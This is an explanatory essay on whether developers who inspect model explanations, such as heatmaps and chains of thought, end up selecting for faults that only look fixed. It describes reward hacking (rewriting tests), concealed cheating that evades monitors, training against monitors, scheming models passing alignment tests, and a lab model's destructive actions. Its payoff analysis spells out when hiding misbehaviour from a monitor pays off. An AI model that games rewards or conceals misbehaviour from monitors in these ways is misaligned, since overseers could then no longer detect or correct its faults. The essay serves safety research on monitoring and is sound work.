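# Does human inspection of explanations during development select for explanations that merely look right?

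## What developers do with a model's explanations

In machine learning, an explanation is anything that a person reads as an account of why a model gave a particular output. People need explanations because nobody writes a model's rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights alone.

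Most readers of explanations are the people building the model. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, found that most of the explanations organisations use serve engineers debugging a model, not the people affected by its decisions. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and just over half named debugging as a goal. Moshkovitz and colleagues also complain that explanations rarely influence real work, because people often generate them and then discard them. Explanations that lead to no changes have no selective effect, so the relevant case is the inspection loop, in which a developer reads an explanation, changes something because of it, and reads again.

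### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a developer trains a neural network to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital sees far more pneumonia than the other, and its technicians leave a small metal marker in the corner of every image. The network scores well on new images from both hospitals. The developer then makes a saliency map, a heatmap that highlights the parts of an image that, by some calculation, mattered most to the output. The map highlights the marker instead of the lung.

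*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) uses three of the several ways to calculate such a map. The simplest takes the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Occlusion blanks out one patch of the image at a time, in a 15-by-15 grid, and records how much the output changes.

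Attention weights are the fractions that a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, computes at each position in a text to set how much it draws on each other position. A developer can plot them without extra computation. In a plot for "The plate hit the table and it broke", a thick line from "it" to "plate" looks like an explanation of how the model interpreted the pronoun.

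A feature label is a short description, such as "mentions of Paris", of a direction or unit inside a network. The usual first step is to train a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains this step for general readers. A language model then writes the labels. In the pipeline described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), it reads 40 short excerpts that activated a feature and proposes what they have in common. A scoring model then uses the label to predict which other excerpts activate the feature, and the label is scored by how well it predicts them.

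The last kind of explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Asked how many eggs are unbroken if three boxes hold twelve each and five eggs are broken, a model may write "36 minus 5 is 31" and then answer 31. Developers read this text to look for faults. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models exploiting a flaw in their training often write plainly that they are doing so ("Let's hack"), and that the text also helps developers notice broken tests.

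Today's reasoning models learn to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, and the training process scores each one with a number called the reward, then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This requires a way to score attempts, but not a correct answer for the model to copy. When the reward depends only on the final answer, it shapes the reasoning only indirectly, by favouring reasoning that leads to good answers.

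Laboratories now combine several of these readings. Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos 5 by analysing its internals as well as its behaviour, and concluded that the model internally represented some of its destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce explanations that people find natural but that may not match what the model did.

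They distinguish convincing explanations from faithful ones because of what can happen when someone relies on an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should not involve people's judgement of how good an explanation is, because that judgement measures plausibility. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation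 when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with how the model worked.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how far and how often. For example, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a feature that an automatic labeller identified as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology. Their system then tested competing labels on fresh prompts, and the best ones all described the feature as responding to informal French in texts about fixing technical problems. The first label had the topic roughly right but missed the main pattern, the informal French.

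A faithful heatmap of a bad model looks bad, so the bright corner in the X-ray developer's heatmap may be accurate. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) makes the general point that if a model works in a way people find odd, an accurate explanation will look odd too and will score lower on any metric based on plausibility.

Developers follow the rule loosely at best. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is a check on plausibility. Another answer, that they had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, applied to 24%. Respondents could give several answers, so some of the 44% may also have run better tests. But the share who said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality was also 44%.

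### One heatmap, four responses

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) divides the debugging loop into three steps: people see explanations, they give feedback, and the feedback is used to update the model. Its worked example is a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. Crowd workers saw which words had counted most in a text classifier's decisions on ten examples, and picked out the words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier performed better on new text after each round.

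That case shows that the loop can work, but it counts as a success because of the model's performance on new text, not because the word lists became tidier. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly treats debugging as a decision in which the developer picks a changed model, and the value of that choice is the model's accuracy on test data. The explanation only helps the developer choose. Problems start when the developer lacks the right test data and judges the model by how the explanation looks instead.

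The X-ray developer is in that position, and real developers have been too. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% of images were positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1% were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system. Ranking the images from the first two hospitals by hospital alone scored 0.861. The researchers also trained a separate network to identify which of the two hospitals an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Some of its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

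To deal with the bright corner, the developer might first paint over it in every image and train again, which changes the data and, through the data, the model. The heatmap will look better because it can no longer highlight the marker. The model will also be better if the marker was its main clue to the hospital, but a finding by Zech and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it was. They divided X-rays into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of those were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping the images to the lungs may not help either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on images cropped this way still learned cues specific to the source of the data. A heatmap of such a network can only highlight the lungs, so it would correctly show where the evidence was but still mislead a reader about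 what the evidence was.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how highlighting lets a developer distinguish errors where the model used the wrong part of the input from errors where it drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. A heatmap centred on the lung helps the developer check only for the first kind of error.

Alternatively, the developer could leave the network alone and switch to another heatmap method. The model stays the same, so only the explanation can improve. The first map may have been misleading, in which case the network may have used the lung all along, but it is just as possible that the first map was accurate and the second merely looks better. Methods do disagree about the same model. In an experiment by Viviano and colleagues, heatmaps of ordinary X-ray classifiers overlapped the central part of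 the image by 0.33 with integrated gradients and 0.41 with occlusion, where 1 would be a perfect match. Developers also have many methods to try. Respondents to a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named 16 techniques for scoring parts of an input, and 53% had picked their method for ease of implementation or good documentation, while 29% cited the rigorous research behind it.

A more forceful response is to penalise heat on the marker during training. The developer marks the region where heat is allowed and has the training procedure minimise a sum:

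total loss = classification error + λ × (heat outside the allowed region)

The number λ sets how much the heatmap counts. This is training against an explanation, and it acts directly on the weights. Training can lower the sum by stopping the network from using the marker, as the developer wants, or by having the network use it in a way the heatmap does not register. A gradient reflects only very small changes to a pixel, so a network incurs almost no penalty if its output stays flat under small changes but would jump if the whole marker were removed. Viviano and colleagues tried penalties of this sort on real X-rays and found that better heatmaps and better performance often did not coincide.

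The developer could also retrain the network ten times from different random starting points and keep the version whose heatmap falls on the lung. The heatmap then determines which network is kept but doesn't affect any network's weights. Retrained networks can perform differently. In the same study, ten retrainings of one ordinary classifier averaged 0.70 on shifted test data, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The developer ends up with a better model if the networks that depend least on the marker are also the ones with heat on the lung. But if all ten depend on the marker about equally and their heatmaps differ by chance, choosing the best-looking heatmap does little to reduce that dependence. If each run has a one-in-five chance of producing a good-looking heatmap, at least one of the ten will do so 89% of the time.

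Developers can therefore select different things, where selecting means keeping some candidates and dropping others by a criterion. A developer who chooses among the retrained networks selects a model, and one who tries heatmap methods until they like the result selects an explanation method. A developer who publishes the one good heatmap and leaves out the other nine runs or the other methods also selects the reported result, which requires no change to the model or the method.

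Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it their target. A heatmap's appearance may carry information about a network before anyone acts on it. It is much less clear how much of that information remains after a developer has responded by cleaning the data, changing the method, training on the map or using it to pick a winner, and the answer may differ among the four. The resulting explanation may be as faithful as its improved look suggests, or it may be more or less faithful.

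## The view that acting on explanations selects for hidden faults

When the X-ray developer paints over the metal marker and retrains, the loss does not include a score for the heatmap. On the most pessimistic view of the inspection loop, keeping the heatmap out of the loss gives little protection. A developer who fixes the faults that explanations reveal leaves the other faults in place, and the next round of training builds on those. On this view, the explanations would look clean after enough rounds even if the model had improved very little.

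### Pressure across training runs

Korbak and colleagues make the claim about chains of thought (CoT) while discussing reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests that its code has to pass. Developers who notice this in the model's reasoning can fix the training environment (the tasks and scoring programs that produce the reward) so that the trick no longer earns the reward. Although the reasoning itself never receives a score, Korbak and colleagues warn that this use of monitoring "might put evolutionary pressure on CoT across multiple training runs".

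Proponents of this view don't spell out the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. Suppose that twenty training tasks contain a flaw that a model can exploit. On twelve of them the model writes openly about the exploit, and on the other eight its reasoning reads like ordinary work. The developer repairs the twelve and trains a new model. Exploits now earn reward only on the other eight tasks, so the new run reinforces exploits that come with ordinary-looking reasoning. Because training on every task adjusts the same weights, the model may learn to do the same on tasks outside the eight.

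The second model may start from the same weights as the first. The collection of tasks carries over between the runs, and the developer has filtered it by reading explanations, so "evolutionary" describes that collection better than it describes the model.

Korbak and colleagues describe a second indirect route, through the people who rate a model's answers. If the raters can see the reasoning, it may sway their ratings. Developers use those ratings to build a reward model, a network that predicts what raters will like, so the raters' taste in reasoning can influence training even if the reward model is given only final answers.

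Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, extends the claim to developers who use monitoring results to help choose training methods and architectures, or who suppress some outputs because of those results. Schulz concludes that all these practices "create selection pressure favoring misaligned behaviors that evade detection".

Schulz makes the claim without the "might", but neither paper reports an experiment in which this indirect pressure acted alone, so for now the argument rests on its logic. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and a person reading its explanations would catch each of 90 faults with probability 0.9 and each of the other 10 with probability 0.3. One round of reading and repair leaves, on average, 9 of the easily caught faults and 7 of the others. A second round leaves about 1 and 5.

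The model is much better, and even the number of hard-to-catch faults has halved. But they now make up more than four fifths of all faults, up from a tenth. The first reading caught 84% of the faults present, and a third would catch only about 39%, so a clean result is now much weaker evidence that the model has no faults. Filtering alone is enough to cause this. The stronger claim, that inspection leaves a model with more hidden faults than it would otherwise have had, holds only if something also turns visible faults into hidden ones or creates new hidden ones. Further training could do that, because a model that can no longer earn reward by one exploit may learn another.

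### Detectors and dashboards

This worry is older than reasoning models. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A detector can stop flagging a fault because the fault is gone or because the detector now misses it, and an optimiser that uses only the detector's output treats both cases the same.

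Yudkowsky says that the optimisation works "partially" in each direction, but doesn't explain how to work out the proportions. He is also talking about explicit optimisation, which describes a developer who adds a heatmap penalty to the loss much better than it describes one who reads heatmaps and edits the data. Applying his argument to the second developer requires showing that a series of ordinary repairs can amount to optimisation.

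Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, comes closer to showing this with the example of a software executive who worries about errors. He pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers fix some real errors, but they also stop writing code that reports errors, and the software starts failing silently. Customers are no better off, and the executive has lost the information he needed to improve the product.

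Wentworth mainly criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs become its reward, but he extends the argument to any organisation that iterates until it sees no more problems. People systematically overlook some kinds of mistake, so a process that removes only the mistakes they notice will favour the rest, even if nobody deliberately hides anything.

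Without the bonus, a developer who reads the dashboard and fixes what appears there leaves the silent failures alone but has no reason to add to them. Someone inspecting explanations falls between the developer with the bonus and the one without. The X-ray developer isn't paid for tidy heatmaps but does stop working once they look right, whether the last change removed the fault or only hid it. This stopping rule can leave faults in place even if nobody is optimising anything. If the developer tries one change after another until the heatmap looks good, and a third of the changes that would produce a good heatmap only hide the fault, then about a third of such searches will end with the fault still there.

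Wentworth adds that iteration also fails when people don't know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no amount of laboratory engine testing would have exposed its effects on people, which took decades to appear. Similarly, a developer who checks heatmaps for metal markers and image borders is testing only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

OpenAI went through a round of this kind of loop in 2026, with evaluations in place of the dashboard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to develop new evaluations. The pessimistic view would predict such misses, since any fault that survives to internal use has already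 passed the existing checks. The episode also counts in favour of the loop, because a different source of evidence, people using the model, revealed the faults. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, accepts that iteration can work when developers use it to find the underlying problem, but objects to using it to "patch the marginal issue over and over".

A reply to Wentworth, *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), objects that whether iteration works depends partly on what people do now. For explanations, this is a reason to build methods that expose more faults. Fewer faults would then escape notice, though any remaining selection would favour the ones these methods missed.

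### When does a penalty favour concealment?

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) gives a way to calculate which effect is stronger, which Yudkowsky's "partially" leaves open. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats a correction made through training as selection, much as an antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. His model starts with direct pressure, in the form of a penalty for detected cheating, and addresses indirect pressure only later.

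In the model, an agent works through a series of tasks, some of which have no legitimate solution. On each task it can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task is unsolvable. A monitor checks for cheating. "Concealed" means only that the monitor catches this cheating less often than open cheating, so the agent need not intend to hide anything.

Completing a task or cheating successfully earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task reduces the agent's net reward by *e*, any cheating reduces it by *k*, and concealing the cheating reduces it by a further *c*. An honest agent can't complete an unsolvable task, so it gives up and nets 0. The agent may not know which tasks are solvable, and *w* is the probability it assigns to a task being unsolvable. Honest work therefore earns (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*) on average.

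The frequencies of the four actions change during training according to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. An action's frequency grows at a rate proportional to its current frequency multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average payoff, so actions with above-average payoffs become more common. If one action has the highest payoff and the agent takes it at least occasionally, it eventually replaces the others.

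Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, both costs of cheating are 0.05, and honest effort costs 0.3. (These numbers are illustrative. Hochberg's own example has a weaker monitor, which catches only 10% of concealed cheating.) The four actions have the following payoffs under each of the three corrections, or patches, that Hochberg compares. In the last column, *s* is the share of reports the developer checks, and a correct report earns the full reward of 1.

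| Action | No patch | Penalty | Repair | Penalty plus paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.70 × (1 − *w*) | 0.70 × (1 − *w*) | 0.70 × (1 − *w*) | 0.70 × (1 − *w*) |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − *s* × (1 − *w*) |

Before any patch, detection has no consequences and open cheating pays best on every task. The penalty withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects a cheat. Open cheating now pays 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05, and concealed cheating pays 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60. In general, concealed cheating beats open cheating when

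detection of open cheating − detection of concealed cheating > *c*

Here the gap between the two detection rates is 0.6 and concealment itself carries a penalty of 0.05, so the condition holds easily. This gap drives the selection. A monitor that caught open and concealed cheating equally often would give concealment no advantage, however poor the monitor was, and raising the detection rate for open cheating alone widens the gap.

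The second condition says when the penalty gets rid of cheating on unsolvable tasks. Honest work earns nothing there, so cheating stops only if concealed cheating pays less than zero, which requires

detection of concealed cheating > 1 − *c* − *k*

At this level of difficulty for cheating and concealment, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating, three times the share it actually catches. As cheating and concealment become easier, the required share approaches 100%.

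The penalty does work on tasks that the agent is confident it can solve. Honest work yields 0.70 on a task that certainly has a solution, compared with 0.60 for concealed cheating. If the agent thinks a task has probability *w* of being unsolvable, honest work yields 0.70 × (1 − *w*) on average, so concealed cheating yields more once *w* exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. Real collections of tasks can exceed that threshold. According to Hochberg, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, before July 2026. If those 198 were all unsolvable and an agent couldn't tell which they were, it would put *w* at 22% for every task, and under these payoffs it would cheat covertly on the solvable ones too.

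A developer might not notice for some time, because the monitor raises fewer alarms as concealed cheating spreads. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of concealed to open cheating grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the advantage of concealment. If open cheating starts out 100 times as common as concealed cheating instead of 10 times, concealed cheating takes only twice as long to overtake it. In one of Hochberg's simulations, where the agent can't tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, behavior really does improve at first, with honest work becoming nearly universal before concealed cheating replaces it.

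Other learning rules make this much slower. Hochberg also trained small neural networks by policy gradients, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which an action has to occur before its reward can make it more common. When about 1% of initial actions were concealed cheating, the cheating took over the unsolvable tasks after a median of 250 updates. At 0.1%, the median was 18,450, and in 7 of 20 runs the cheating hadn't taken over after 20,000 updates. A hidden fault that is rare enough at the start may not spread within a training run of realistic length.

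Adding a penalty for each detected cheat increases the advantage of concealed over open cheating. With the numbers above, and a monitor that never flags honest work, the penalty has to exceed twice the reward to remove the incentive for concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks. The developer can't calculate that threshold from the monitor's alarms, because it depends on how many concealed cheats the monitor misses.

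### Repair and its limits

The second patch removes the reward for cheating, for example by making the test files read-only so that the agent can't rewrite them. Concealed cheating then has a payoff of −0.10 and open cheating −0.05, both lower than the payoffs for honest work and for giving up. Detection no longer affects the payoffs, so the agent gains nothing by concealing its cheating. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post that cautiously favours some use of monitors in training, lists repairing the environment first among possible responses to detected misbehaviour, and judges a plain penalty "pretty likely to teach hard-to-detect misbehavior".

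Hochberg's third patch keeps the penalty and rewards the agent for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable. With the numbers above, the developer has to check at least 30% of reports, or the agent will earn more from a false report than from honest work on a task it knows it can solve. If the developer checks about 47%, the agent works honestly when it thinks the chance that a task is unsolvable is below 14%, and reports the task when it thinks the chance is higher. Checking more than that brings back concealed cheating. If the developer checks every report, reporting earns only *w*, and concealed cheating is the agent's best choice whenever that chance is between 14% and 60%.

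The order of the changes also matters. When Hochberg introduced the penalty and the reward together in 100 simulations with a single network, half of the runs were still stuck in concealed cheating after 8,000 updates. With the reward introduced first, 98 of 100 ended in reporting. He notes that OpenAI has adopted a similar fix by rewarding models that correctly identify a broken task.

Of the three patches, repair is the closest to what developers do when they read explanations and then fix the data or the environment. It performs best in the model because Hochberg assumes that it removes the reward for every way of cheating. He acknowledges that developers repair the flaws their monitors reveal, so repair may also favour cheating that monitors can't see. His equations don't cover this possibility, and he cites Korbak and colleagues for it, so he is repeating their argument rather than adding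 separate support.

In the X-ray case, painting over the marker is an incomplete repair. It leaves the many other clues to the hospital that Zech and colleagues found, and training still rewards the network for using them. The network can therefore switch to clues within the lung area, where a bright heatmap doesn't look suspicious. It has no monitor to evade and needs no extra work to hide the fault.

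Nobody has run that sequence on the hospital images and measured whether reliance on the hidden clues rises after the repair. Reliance might not rise if the network was already using all the clues together. The repair would then be a partial success that looks complete, which is the weaker of the two outcomes in the arithmetic about 100 faults.

### From monitors to people reading explanations

How well Hochberg's model describes human inspection depends on what the person does after reading an explanation. It applies almost directly to the developer who penalises heat outside the lung. The heatmap is the monitor, the penalty enters the loss, and any use of the marker that the heatmap doesn't show corresponds to concealed cheating. Hochberg's model applies least to switching to another heatmap method, which leaves the weights unchanged. Hochberg holds that fixes of this kind, such as filters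 on a model's outputs, exert no selection on the model by themselves.

Hochberg disagrees about output filters with Schulz, who counts suppressing outputs among the sources of selection pressure. Hochberg is right about the individual model, because a filter doesn't change its weights. A filter could still create selection pressure later if developers train the next model on the outputs that got through, or judge a training method by how few outputs the filter blocked.

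Most human inspection falls between these cases, and the model describes it only loosely. The model assumes that the monitor checks every attempt and that its verdicts go straight into the reward. A person reads a small sample, usually between training runs, and then decides on a change that may have little to do with any single attempt. Hochberg does consider penalties that apply to only some detections, and this case suggests that sparse inspection can favour hidden faults in principle but too weakly to matter. With the numbers used here, concealment keeps its advantage over open cheating as long as the developer punishes more than about one detected cheat in twelve. But at one in ten the advantage is 0.01 instead of 0.55, so under the replicator equation concealed cheating would take 55 times as long to overtake open cheating from the same starting point.

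His treatment of several monitors applies more easily to people. If seven monitors each caught 30% of concealed cheating and their misses were independent, together they would catch about 92%, just enough to satisfy the second condition. If more than a tenth of concealed cheating falls in a blind spot that all the monitors share, no number of monitors can satisfy it. Likewise, seven colleagues who look at the same heatmap may correct one another's misreadings, but none of them can notice a fault that the heatmap doesn't show.

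Training and human selection also differ in where the hidden faults come from. Gradient-based training moves a model's behaviour towards higher reward, so a penalty can produce behaviour that the monitor misses even if the model hardly ever behaved that way before. A person who keeps one finished model and drops another can only choose from what training has already produced. Hochberg counts this as selection too, and mentions that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4. Matt MacDermott argues that choosing between models by such a test is very different from training on it.

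Selection without gradients can produce programs that evade a test, given enough generations. In an experiment that Hochberg recounts, Charles Ofria eliminated digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, whenever they replicated faster than their parents in a separate test. The organisms evolved to detect the test and pause their replication during it. They evolved through random mutation and inheritance over many generations, whereas a developer choosing among ten retrained networks selects from a single generation.

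There is still little evidence for Hochberg's model. He says that its application to training language models is untested, and in 266 published training runs that he reanalysed, code that passed the visible tests but failed the others was less of a problem under heavier penalties. In some of the experiments he lists, however, training against a monitor left the misbehaviour in place but made it harder to detect. Because of this risk, OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample. This evidence all concerns penalties. The case for the indirect route, through reading explanations and repairing faults, so far rests on a sound argument that filtering changes the mix of faults, and on a conjecture that later training will replace the removed faults with hidden ones.

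## The view that choosing between models by inspection is unlike training them

The X-ray developer retrains the network ten times and keeps the version with the best heatmap, but never changes a network's weights because of its heatmap. Hochberg still counts this as selection. However, random restarts are undirected, like biological mutations, so the developer's preference doesn't make any restart more likely to produce a good-looking heatmap, whereas training on the heatmap would. Matt MacDermott, who writes on AI safety, argued in March 2025 that this difference largely determines whether a test is still informative once a developer has acted on it.

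The argument came from comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay about handing safety research over to AI systems. One commenter asked what developers should do if they find that a model is scheming, or secretly working against them. The commenter thought that training against the signs would mostly produce a better schemer, so the developers would have to stop. MacDermott proposed that they could instead discard the model and train another by a different method. He was discussing misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, but the reasoning applies to any fault and any test, including a person looking at a heatmap.

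### Discarding failures or training them away

Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and one in ten produces an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because a very small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

In MacDermott's preferred procedure, the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, and runs the test only at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and draws another idea. Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a passing model is aligned:

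P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 from each group pass. That is 18% of all candidates, so the developer needs about 5.6 tries on average to get one that passes.

Alternatively, the developer adds a term to the loss that penalizes failing the test. MacDermott thinks that a model trained this way has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with no test. Where training would have produced a detectably misaligned model, it now produces a misaligned model with the small change needed to pass the test.

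The 50% follows mathematically from the setup. The test plays no part in producing the models, so the ones that pass are a random sample of the passing models the list can produce. The 10% is MacDermott's judgement about what training would do, and he says nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path training takes through the possible settings of the weights.

The figure may not be as low as 10% in every case. One reply to MacDermott points out that a small distance between failing and passing models doesn't alone determine where training ends up, because the rest of the loss matters too. If the original loss is ten units lower for misaligned models that fail than for those that pass, a penalty of one unit will change little. Wehner and Fritz (2025) also provide some experimental evidence in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They trained language models against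 probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of a trait in a model's internal activity. One of their methods, which trains on preferences between responses, left toxicity easier for probes to detect than classifier-based training did, and probes retrained afterwards recovered high accuracy. Toxicity is a much simpler fault than a hidden goal, but the result shows that training against a detector doesn't always stop the detector from working.

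MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Their test is whether a person can translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stops people in the street and asks, and the first person who can translate it does speak French. Bob uses the same test but announces it and the prize on a poster, and the next passer-by looks up the translation on ChatGPT. Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

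The X-ray developer acts like Alice when choosing among ten finished networks and like Bob when adding a heatmap penalty to the loss. Painting over the metal marker and retraining fits neither description, because the developer has made a change in response to a failed inspection, and nobody yet knows whether it fixed the fault.

### Adjusting models instead of discarding them

MacDermott's two cases are the ends of a range. The following calculation, which is not his, uses his numbers to fill in the middle. Suppose the developer discards some of the models that fail and adjusts a share *h* of them until they pass, and that these adjustments change nothing except the test result. Of all candidates, 9% are aligned and pass straight away, 1% are aligned and fail, and 81% are misaligned and fail. The chance that a passing model is aligned is then

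(0.09 + 0.01*h*) / (0.18 + 0.82*h*)

| Share of failed models adjusted until they pass (*h*) | Candidates that end up passing | Average tries needed | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 3.8 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Most of the damage comes early because failing models outnumber passing ones by more than four to one, and nearly 99% of the failures are misaligned. Even a few cosmetic repairs therefore add many misaligned models to the small pool that passes. Adjusting also looks efficient because the developer gets an acceptable model in fewer tries.

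Real debugging is better than this, because some repairs work. If a share *g* of the adjusted misaligned models become aligned, the numerator grows by 0.81*hg*. The chance then stays at 50% or above for any *h*, as long as *g* is at least 49%. So under MacDermott's assumptions, a developer whose repairs work more than about half the time does better by repairing than by discarding, and also needs fewer tries. With a more accurate test, an untouched model that passes is more trustworthy, so repairs have to succeed more often to match it.

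AI companies adjust models as well as discard them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a plan in which developers audit a model during fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes its behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change something and train again. In an early example, developers evaluated partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found reward hacking on coding tasks. They adjusted the fine-tuning, which reduced but did not eliminate the reward hacking.

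The plan calls for changes that treat the cause of a warning sign rather than mask its first symptoms, which means keeping *g* high. Even so, according to the essay, every pass through the loop applies some selection pressure against the audits. The essay suggests that a developer with many different, excellent checks might repeat the loop thousands of times without doing much harm to them, while one with only two or three checks could be unlucky and fail after a handful of passes. The essay notes that these estimates depend on how common misalignment is to begin with.

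Rewinding also differs from drawing a new idea from the list, because the model keeps everything it learned before the point developers return to. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the chance of success on the next try depends on how far back the developers go and how much they learned about what went wrong. A fault that arose before the return point may remain after the rewind, and the new round of fine-tuning may then hide it.

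### When all the ideas fail together

MacDermott gets 50% by assuming that each idea has an independent one-in-ten chance of working. A reader objected that alignment may instead turn out to be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. MacDermott agreed that the argument matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy, and so thought testing would still help.

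The objection is stronger than this exchange suggests. Suppose there is a one-in-nine chance that alignment is easy, in which case 90% of ideas work, and that otherwise none do. On average, one idea in ten still works, and a model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a failure is now evidence that alignment is hard. A model that passes on the second try has only a 17% chance of being aligned, and one that passes on the third try has a 4% chance. A developer who keeps going until something passes ends up with an aligned model about 11% of the time, hardly better than the 10% expected without a test.

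This example is extreme, but training attempts usually have a lot in common. The people behind them read one another's work and train on similar data. The X-ray developer's ten networks differ only in their random starting points, and all learn from images in which many regions reveal the hospital. If the first nine heatmaps fall on the marker and the tenth falls on the lung, the nine failures are a reason to suspect the tenth network too. A developer who reports only the tenth heatmap leaves out evidence that readers need to judge it.

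### Weak tests and rare successes

Another objection is that aligned models may be much rarer than one in ten and real tests much less than 90% accurate. MacDermott accepts this. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, the odds that a model is aligned rise from 1:99 to 2:99 when it passes, which is about a 2% chance. He claims that discarding models that fail is better than training against the test, which can be true even when neither is good enough.

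Passing several tests can be stronger evidence of alignment than passing one, provided that the tests fail independently. With MacDermott's original numbers, a model that passes two independent tests has a 90% chance of being aligned, though only 9% of candidates pass both. With the weak test, a model would have to pass seven independent tests for the chance to exceed half. But explanations of the same network may miss the same problems, so tests based on them are unlikely to be independent.

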